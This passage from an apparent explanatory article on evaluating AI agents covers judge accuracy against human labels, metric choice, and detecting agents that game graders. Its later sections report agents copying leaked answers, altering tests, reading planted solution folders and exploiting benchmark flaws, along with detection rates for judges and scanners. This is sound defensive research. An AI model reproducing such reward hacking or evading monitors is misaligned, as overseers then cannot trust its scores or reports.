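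Wang and colleagues also varied what the simple judge received. At roughly equal cost, it was more accurate with fewer, clearer screenshots than with more, blurrier ones. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 91.2% with up to 16 screenshots, 90.6% with 48 at a lower resolution, and 86.6% with 192 at a lower resolution still. In another test, with only three full-resolution screenshots, its accuracy was 87.1%. Adding the agent's stated reasoning raised this to 88.8%, and also adding the list of screen elements raised it to 89.9%. Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing from either. The test used the agents' own reasoning, whereas *Gaming the Judge* used rewritten reasoning, so the gain does not show that an agent's stated reasoning is safe to trust.

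The best combination, the simple judge on Gemini 3 Flash, had an accuracy of 90.9% and a precision of 87.6%. The best web judge's precision was lower, at 69.8%, because only about 27% of the web runs were successes, compared with 53% of the phone runs. On a set with the same share of successes as the phone runs, the web judge's precision would also have been about 88%. The phone judge wrongly passed about 15% of failures and the web judge about 13%. The phone judge had higher recall, recognizing 96.3% of successes compared with the web judge's 83.1%, but the tasks differ too, so this gain may not be entirely due to better models.

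Two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five adapted methods misjudged. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails. The most common cause was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and overlooked a task completed earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 such runs were false passes. These judges often accepted partial work or ignored a condition, such as a request for the *nearest* parking lot. Only 22 runs were misjudged this widely with both models.

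How strict or lenient a judge is depends on the method as well as the model. GPT-5 mini rejected 38% of successes when given only the final state, but fewer than 5% with SPA-Bench's full set of screenshots. With the simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL rejected more successes and accepted more failures than GPT-5 mini.

### Comparing a judge with a person

Two to four people independently labeled each phone run, and before discussing their disagreements, pairs of them agreed on 88.4% of their labels. The judge's 90.9% accuracy was measured against the labels that remained after that discussion, so the two figures don't show that the judge is better than a person.

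Suppose exactly two people labeled every run. They agree on 88.4% of the runs, and both match the final label there. On the other 11.6%, one of them matches it and the other doesn't. The average person therefore matches the final label on

88.4 + 11.6 / 2 = 94.2%

of the runs, which is higher than the judge's 90.9%. But this comparison favors people, because their own labels determined the final one.

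Comparing the judge with each person's first label would be fairer, but the result depends on which runs the judge gets wrong. The judge agrees with the average person on about 85% of runs if all its mistakes are on runs where the two people agreed, and on about 94% if they are all on runs where the two disagreed. An evaluator cannot tell from the published averages whether the judge agrees with people more or less than they agree with each other. Finding out requires the original labels, or new labels from someone who took no part in the discussion.

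### Precision or F1

Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because developers use judges to select training examples. A developer may run an agent many times and train a model on the runs that the judge passes. If the judge passes a failed run, the model is trained on a mistake, but if it fails a successful run, a good example is only left out of the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested which statistics predict whether a judge will rank agents correctly. For each of their 30 combinations of method and model, they ranked 24 agents by the judge's pass rates. They measured how well this ranking matched the one from human labels with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. The judge's F1 and accuracy strongly predicted this match (correlations of 0.90 and 0.89), but its precision did not predict it (0.00).

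A few of the 30 judges show why:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Match with the human ranking | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 91.7% | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

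The judge in the last row is rarely wrong when it passes a run, but it rejects a third of successful runs. If it rejects some agents' successes more often than others', the ranking of the agents changes. Precision doesn't measure these rejections because it covers only the runs the judge passed.

The web study contains an example of both effects. These are the agents' overall success rates according to each grader:

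| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (without the visual tasks) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The rules have higher precision than the judge, but they ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The rules passed about half as many of GPT-4o's runs as the experts did, but nearly as many of Qwen2.5-VL's. The judge ranked all four agents in the same order as the experts, although it reduced GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 9 points to less than 4.

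The ranking of the rules and the judge can be reversed when the goal is to select training examples. The rules passed about 197 runs, of which 16% were failures, while the judge passed about 351, of which 30% were failures. A developer who wants few failures among the examples would choose the rules, but one who is short of examples might prefer the judge, because it passed about 245 real successes compared with about 165 for the rules.

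The finding that a judge's precision doesn't predict how well it ranks agents also depends on which judges were tested. The five most precise judges all missed more than a fifth of the successes, so any benefit of precision came with a loss of recall. Between two judges with equal recall, the more precise one would normally rank agents better. The 24 "agents" were also four models, each run on six benchmarks, with success rates from 14% to 89%. Ranking such different cases is easier than separating two close competitors on one leaderboard.

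Wang and colleagues then trained a small phone agent by reinforcement learning, using a grader's verdict on each task it tried as the reward. The agent trained with a rule-based check of the phone's state did best, completing 54.6% of a set of easy tasks. Agents trained with the simple judge completed 45.4% when the judge ran on GPT-5 mini, 42.6% on GPT-5.2 and 39.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. The rule-based check had an advantage because it also graded the final test.

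GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate as judges (88.8%), but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen2.5-VL only 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as its grader did better, which fits the view that false passes do more harm in training than false failures, but the evidence is weak. That agent led by 2.7 points when the two were compared at their best during training, and by the end of training they tied on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also suggests only one training run per grader.

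The choice of statistic therefore follows from the use:

| Use of the judge | Most damaging errors | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training examples | False passes | Precision, on runs with a similar success rate |
| Ranking agents | Errors that affect some agents more than others | F1 or balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), and error rates for each agent |
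| Estimating a success rate | False passes and false fails that don't cancel out | Sensitivity and specificity, to correct the estimate |
| Rewarding an agent in training | Probably false passes | Accuracy first, then precision |

### Changing the judge or the agent

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested this in June 2026 with a benchmark of 133 tasks in simulated iPhone apps. Four people divided up 128 runs by an agent on Claude Opus 4.6, and six models judged the same runs:

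| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (the benchmark's judge) | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 |

With 128 runs, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the order of the first five is uncertain. The result for GPT-5.4 is clearer. It wrongly passed only one run but rejected 27 successes, about half of the 52 runs that the error counts imply people passed. (Another table gives a human pass rate of 35.2%, or 45 runs, which does not match those counts.) The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini matched the human verdict on 89% of the runs.

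Agreement was lower for other agents. GPT-5.4 Mini's verdicts matched human labels on 81% of 32 runs by an agent using the same model (kappa 0.60) and on 75% of 32 runs by a Gemini 3 Flash agent (kappa 0.49). These samples are small, and Jang and colleagues say they did not calibrate the human labels for the Gemini runs as they had for the original set. Still, an evaluator who had tested the judge only on the Opus runs would have overestimated its agreement on the others.

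The GPT judge showed no sign of favoring its own model family. It passed 34.4% of the GPT-5.4 Mini runs, fewer than the 40.6% that people passed. On a larger set of runs by two GPT agents, a Gemini judge was on average 3 points more lenient than the GPT judge. The earlier evidence of self-preference came from written answers and code, so the bias may be weaker when the judge grades screenshots and actions. Another possible explanation is that the GPT judge is strict with all agents.

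### What judges grade well and badly

Current judges perform almost as well as human graders at checking whether a particular result exists when the record shows it. They are much less reliable at judging whether a step helped, whether a subgoal was possible, whether the agent obeyed every instruction in a long run, and whether it did anything it shouldn't have.

The clearest evidence on steps comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD-PRO*, published in September 2026. This benchmark has 305 desktop tasks, split into 2,814 subgoals that mostly have to be completed in order. People labeled every step of an agent's run on each task. An independent reviewer also labeled the steps before seeing the first person's answers, which puts human and judge on the same scale. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers:

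| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Each question is scored only on the steps where the judge answered the previous question correctly, so the last score leaves out some of the hardest steps. But the judge also did well on whole subgoals, correctly identifying whether the agent had completed them 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer.

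Graders can reasonably disagree about whether an agent made partial progress, such as when it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. People also agreed less on progress and feasibility than on the other two questions, but their agreement was still high, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

The judge overestimated feasibility. It rated the subgoal impossible in only 5.1% of steps, while people did so in 15.3%. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model without any reasoning rated the subgoal impossible in 9.7% of steps. However, more reasoning raised the score on completion from 67.8 to 94.3.

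A cheaper judge can be good enough for judging completion but not progress. GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about one sixteenth as much, scored 93.3 on completion and 52.8 on progress. The test covers only one family of judges because models from other companies could not handle requests with hundreds of screenshots.

Giving a judge one step at a time doesn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that examined each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. It wrongly credited 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run, because one misleading screenshot was enough for a false pass regardless of what happened later.

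The study also broke down the judge's errors by type of criterion. The judge made no errors on the 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but with so few criteria, the true error rate could be as high as 12%. It disagreed with people on 11.5% of the 270 criteria about whether the agent had opened an app, which should be just as visible. It disagreed on 15.1% of those about whether the agent had reported the right information. Visible actions seem easier to grade, but the advantage is smaller than the result for taps and selections suggests.

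Long-range instruction following and side effects are the subject of Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, an October 2026 benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task. Programs check for seven kinds of misbehavior in code and files, such as invalid code, deleted files and changes to unrelated files. For the remaining three kinds, and for whether the agent did what it was asked, the benchmark uses a judge. Three people labeled 200 runs, and a majority vote decided each label. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with those labels, with kappa in parentheses:

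| Criterion | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the required files and no others | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Followed the instructions | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Left the computing environment intact | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did not waste computing resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

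Gemini 3 Flash's result on file reading is the only one in the table that is strong by both measures. On that task, each model had a list of the required files to look for in the log. Even so, the other two models agreed with human graders barely more than chance would predict.

Instruction following had the lowest raw agreement for two of the three judges. Do and colleagues attribute this to the need to follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets all the requirements. The iPhone benchmark's results are consistent with this explanation, although eight errors are too few to confirm it. The judge's five errors on tasks that involved several apps were all false fails, while its three errors on single-app tasks were all false passes.

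The kappas do not support Do and colleagues' description of the agreement on environment changes and wasted resources as strong. If people found violations in only 4 of 200 runs, a judge that never reported any would agree with them on 98% of runs. As Do and colleagues point out, kappa can be misleadingly low when violations are this rare. However, if the kappas come from the same 200 labels, the negative values imply that neither Gemini 3 Flash nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged any of the runs in which people found a violation. The sample therefore contains no evidence that these judges can detect either problem. Yet the benchmark relies on Gemini 3 Flash for one of its most striking results, that an agent made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of system tasks.

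A random sample contains too few violations to test such a judge properly, so an evaluator would have to add runs with known violations. When a side effect leaves a trace, a program that compares the environment before and after the run is a better choice than a judge. For harm that leaves no trace, the evaluator should ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the agent disclosed information about anyone other than the customer. A person should then check every run the judge flags and a sample of the rest.

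## Finding agents that game the grader

Human labels measure how often a grader errs on ordinary runs. But a capable agent may search for the grader's weaknesses, since exploiting one can be easier than doing the task. An agent games the grader when it gets a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose the evaluator of the refund simulation gives the agent a shell for searching the airline's policy files, and the expected final databases are in a neighboring folder. One agent completes 60 of 100 tasks by following the policy. In one of the other 40, it finds the folder by accident and copies the answer, so it scores 61%. A second agent is no better at applying the policy, but whenever it gets stuck, it searches the disk for another way to pass. It finds the folder every time and scores 100%.

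Labels from the first agent's runs would not reveal the problem, because in those runs the grader passes all 60 real successes and only one of the 40 failures. Correcting the second agent's score with those error rates leaves it at 100%, although the agent earned only 60%. The final database is also correct in all of the second agent's runs, so only the trajectories contain evidence of copying.

### Auditing the benchmark

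An evaluator can look for such weaknesses before testing any agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past cases of gaming and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, which suggests these repairs:

| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Grade outside the agent's environment, with test files the agent cannot change |
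| The agent can reach the answers | Keep answer keys out of the agent's files and limit its internet access |
| The grader runs text from the agent as code | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| The agent's text can act as instructions to a language-model judge | Mark the text off clearly and compare the verdict with a rule-based check |
| String matching is too loose | Require near-exact matches for short answers, and test the matcher on wrong ones |
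| The scoring logic has gaps, such as a crash that does not count as a failure | Confirm that every task goes through the full scoring procedure |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered | Copy the agent's work elsewhere and calculate the score there |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | Grant only what the task requires |

Applying the checklist by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, software that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The coding agent maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for the eight kinds of flaw, and builds an exploit. The exploit must go through the official evaluation procedure and use only information and actions available to an agent under test.

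In May 2026 Wang and colleagues reported the results of running BenchJack on ten benchmarks of coding, web, desktop and terminal tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection in which the exploit passed every task in one database section but less than 90% of tasks overall.

Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much an agent could inflate its score. Thirty flaws in separate tasks might add a few points on a large benchmark, while one flaw in the shared grading software can produce a perfect score.

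Repairs often stopped only the exploit that had prompted them. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits passed almost no tasks, but BenchJack then audited the patched versions and found new exploits. The share of hackable tasks stayed below half its original level in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeating the attack and repair three times brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

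The benchmarks that stayed secure had features such as strong isolation, deterministic scoring and fixed output formats. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained easy to exploit after the first repair. Patching individual weaknesses does not separate an agent and a grader that run in the same place, so the designers have to redesign the benchmark. Even a share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more weaknesses, and a stronger auditor might still find some.

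These audits show what scores an agent could get by cheating, but only recorded runs can show how agents earned their published scores. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the human fix from the project's version history.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws in individual tasks. They took 1,860 terminal tasks from five public collections and told agents to look for ways to pass without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 runs and further checks, they confirmed that 331 tasks (18%) were hackable. Their method found 14 hackable tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all 89. The two results are compatible because BenchJack attacked the setup that all the tasks share. Repairing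 that setup would not fix the flaws in the 14 tasks' own tests.

### Four agents to run before release

The evaluator can extend the dry runs with a reference solution and an idle agent to four test agents, each with a known correct score:

| Test agent | Expected score | Likely cause of a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Zero on every task | The grader gives credit for no work |
| Acts at random | About zero, or the score expected from chance | The answers are easy to guess or the checks are too loose |
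| Submits a known correct solution | Full marks | The task is broken or the grader is too strict |
| Tries to score without doing the work | No more than the agent that does nothing | The grader is exploitable |

The evaluator should examine the do-nothing agent's score on each task, since an average can hide a few tasks that the agent always passes. τ-bench's airline tasks would fail this test, because a do-nothing agent passes 38% of them.

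*How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* (2026), a summary of advice from the Berkeley team behind BenchJack, gives an expected score of about zero for an agent that acts at random. This is reasonable when a task requires many correct choices. But in the refund simulation, an agent that looks up the booking and then flips a coin between refunding and refusing would pass about half the tasks. If the evaluator gives credit only for passing both the permitted and the forbidden task, the agent's score falls to about 25%. Publishing the chance score helps readers avoid mistaking luck for ability.

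*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a known-solution test for benchmarks designed by an AI agent. The software ran the designer's solution through the real grader, and no other agent could attempt the tasks until that solution scored at least 0.9 out of 1. This test cannot detect leaked answers. In one draft benchmark, supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, and both the designer's solution and simple baseline agents scored perfectly. Those scores could also have meant that the tasks were easy, but a language-model reviewer identified the leak by examining the files.

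The fourth agent is told to get the highest score it can without doing the intended work. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on each of their 26 long engineering tasks, which include designing an aircraft and speeding up databases. In some tests, the agents could read the grader's source code. The researchers also confirmed that missing or invalid work received the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution received the expected baseline.

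If one agent fails to find an exploit, others may still succeed. In *Terminal Wrench*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of the runs where it was told to look for a way around it, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who used only Claude would have learned little about the grader from those legitimate runs. Using several models is therefore better, as is reading the successful runs, because a high score can come from a legitimate solution rather than a flaw in the grader.

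### Judges that read the record

Agents may still find exploits that these tests miss, so the evaluator also has to search the recorded runs for them. One option is to have a language model judge whether the agent gamed the grader.

Bercovich and colleagues tested this on 3,632 runs with confirmed gaming and 2,352 legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 gave each run a suspicion score. The researchers then measured how many gaming runs it caught if 5% of legitimate runs triggered a false alarm:

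| What the judge saw of the gaming runs | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The full record | 82% |
| Commentary rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 62% |
| Tool calls and results only | 44% |

The agent's commentary can mislead a judge that grades success, but in this test it helped the judge detect gaming. The agents had been told to look for loopholes, so they had little reason to hide what they were doing. An agent that cheats without such an instruction might be less open, in which case 82% would be too optimistic. The legitimate runs appear to have kept their commentary in all three comparisons, so the experiment does not show how well the judge would do without commentary in any run.

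Most of the judge's alarms are wrong if gaming is rare, as with a guardrail's blocks. Suppose agents game the grader in 100 of 10,000 runs. The judge flags 82 of those and 495 legitimate runs, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. Without the commentary, it flags 44 gaming runs and the same 495 legitimate ones, so only 8% are correct.

A judge's published accuracy may also have been measured on easier material than agent runs. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 responses from six datasets, and the best were right more than 93% of the time. But on the two datasets of multi-step tool use, the four strongest models with results on all six were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate, and the share of gaming they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in topic and in how they were labeled, so tool use may not explain the whole drop.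 The test left out records longer than 32,000 tokens, which excludes many long agent runs.

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test judges on much longer records. It has 169 runs in which agents gamed the grader while working on machine-learning research. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the gaming. The judge has to name the exact commands that game the grader. Many of them, such as a command that trains a model on data reserved for the final test, look like normal work unless the judge understands the task.

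The best judge, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision and 73% recall. Its F1, calculated for each run and then averaged, was 65 out of 100. Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other six models scored below 53. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was almost as high as Claude Opus 5's, at 69%, but its precision was only 55%, so it wrongly flagged more commands.

In 128 of the runs, the researchers had a model insert the gaming commands into a real record and adjust the later outputs to match. They therefore know where the gaming occurs, but the inserted commands may differ from what agents do on their own. The other 41 runs contain natural gaming, which GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find, so the set excludes cases that it missed. Every run contains gaming, so HackBench doesn't measure how often a judge would accuse an agent that did nothing wrong.

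### Comparing runs with one another

A suspicious action can be easier to recognize when the run is compared with others that lack it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this with TRACE, a collection of 517 artificial coding trajectories that a coding agent wrote and software engineers checked. The agent games the task in 268 of them.

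GPT-5.2 achieved a macro-F1 score of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Macro-F1 is not the share of gaming that the judge caught. A judge that never raised an alarm would score about 33% on this collection, so 45% is only a modest improvement.

Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well judges identified the type of gaming. Judges improved more when the group grew from one trajectory to five than from five to ten. They also did better as the share of legitimate trajectories rose from 25% to 90%. This suggests that the method is weaker when every agent exploits the same flaw, because gaming then looks normal within the group. Adding runs known to be legitimate would give judges legitimate behavior to compare against.

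Some of the judges' mistakes had little to do with group size. Judges often accepted gaming if the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or if the agent had openly described its shortcut. They also dismissed fake solutions as poor engineering. They were better at recognizing altered tests than at recognizing misuse of tools or leaked information, which requires more understanding of what the user wanted.

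*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs to find kinds of gaming that nobody has described in advance. It clusters similar actions and highlights the clusters that are more common in one group than in another. In one test, the researchers compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with about 26,000 on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. The comparison revealed clusters in which the agent changed the tests or wrote code for special cases. Earlier researchers had found these patterns by reading full trajectories. A highlighted cluster is only a possible sign of gaming, because two groups of runs can differ for innocent reasons, such as different tasks.

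### Planted traps

Evaluators can also plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to 89 terminal tasks. The benchmark added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. Software logged every attempt to read or change the files, so no judge had to interpret the run.

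Five agents attempted every task under different instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
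| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general instruction to avoid unintended solutions the most realistic condition, because a designer usually can't warn agents about an unknown flaw. The instruction roughly halved access to the folder for four of the models but did not reduce it for Gemini. Half of the first accesses in this condition came in the first quarter of a run, so opening the folder was often not a last resort.

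Results from runs without a warning are harder to interpret. A notice in the folder explained what the files were for, but its published text did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log proves that an agent accessed the files, but not that the agent knew this was wrong or used what it found.

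Automatic logging avoids a judge's errors, but it detects only the planted forms of cheating. An agent that exploits another weakness counts as clean, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on gaming. But the planted folder adds a temptation that ordinary tasks may lack. The results therefore don't show how often agents game the original benchmark.

A model's rate of gaming also varies from test to test. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks, the models gamed 78 to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files more often than the other three models but gamed ImpossibleBench the least.

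### A routine audit

These methods are more useful together, with software searching every run and people checking what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scanners* explains how to set up the software search in Inspect. A scanner often reports only the runs in which it detects a problem, whereas a scorer grades every run. Scanners can work during the evaluation or on stored logs, and they can look for fixed text or ask a language model a question.

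In the refund simulation, a text scanner could search for any command that names the folder of expected databases. A language-model scanner could look for runs in which the agent issued a refund before it knew the fare. As with judges of side effects, the evaluator should first test both scanners on runs with known violations. People should then read every flagged run and a sample of the unflagged passes.

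Reviewers also need a standard of proof. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts a violation only if the record shows how the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Proof of intent is unnecessary if the act is deceptive in itself. The paper's term "unearned pass" covers more runs than those with proven gaming. For example, an idle agent that passes the forbidden-refund task has an unearned pass, but nothing in its record shows that it gamed the grader.

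The agent's record may show that it tried to change a score, but not whether it succeeded. *BenchShield* (2026) found gaming in 314 of 456 runs, but the ordinary records linked almost none of the attempts to the final score. The evaluator therefore also needs to save evidence from the grading, such as the grader's output and copies of the files it used.

Cole and colleagues' audit of OWE-Bench, published in November 2026, is a good example of the full procedure. Fourteen models each attempted the 26 tasks eight times, and language-model reviewers read all 2,912 runs. People then compared each finding that counted with the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. A run counted as gaming only if the commands showed that the agent pursued the score without doing the intended work. Stated reasoning could support a finding but was not required, because some models reveal much more of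 it than others.

The audit found attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Ten involved copying worked examples in a single design task, the kind Cole and colleagues consider least clear-cut. They listed another 11 borderline cases separately and did not count them. People did not check every run that the reviewers had cleared, so the true number could be higher.

No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because grading took place in a separate environment with a clean copy of the checking code. Some agents exploited the tasks themselves, but 30 of the 38 runs with attempts already scored zero. Cole and colleagues set the other eight scores to zero. The "before" figures here follow from the published scores and the reductions they report:

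| Model | Runs set to zero | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | about 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 3 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | about 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Inkling | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

No model's rank changed. OWE-Bench's designers had already tested it against deliberate cheating, so this small effect is not evidence that other benchmarks can skip the audit. Gemini 4 Argon tried to game the grader in 5.3% of its runs, the highest rate of any model, and more of those attempts might have succeeded against a weaker grader.

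Leaving gamed runs out of the average inflates an agent's score, as it does with other disqualified runs. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 refund tasks and reviewers confirm that it gamed five of them. Counting those five as failures gives 65%. Removing them gives 65 out of 95, or 68.4%, so cheating on a task lowers the agent's score less than failing it. Cole and colleagues also released the original scores of the runs they had set to zero, so readers who disagree with a decision can recalculate the result.
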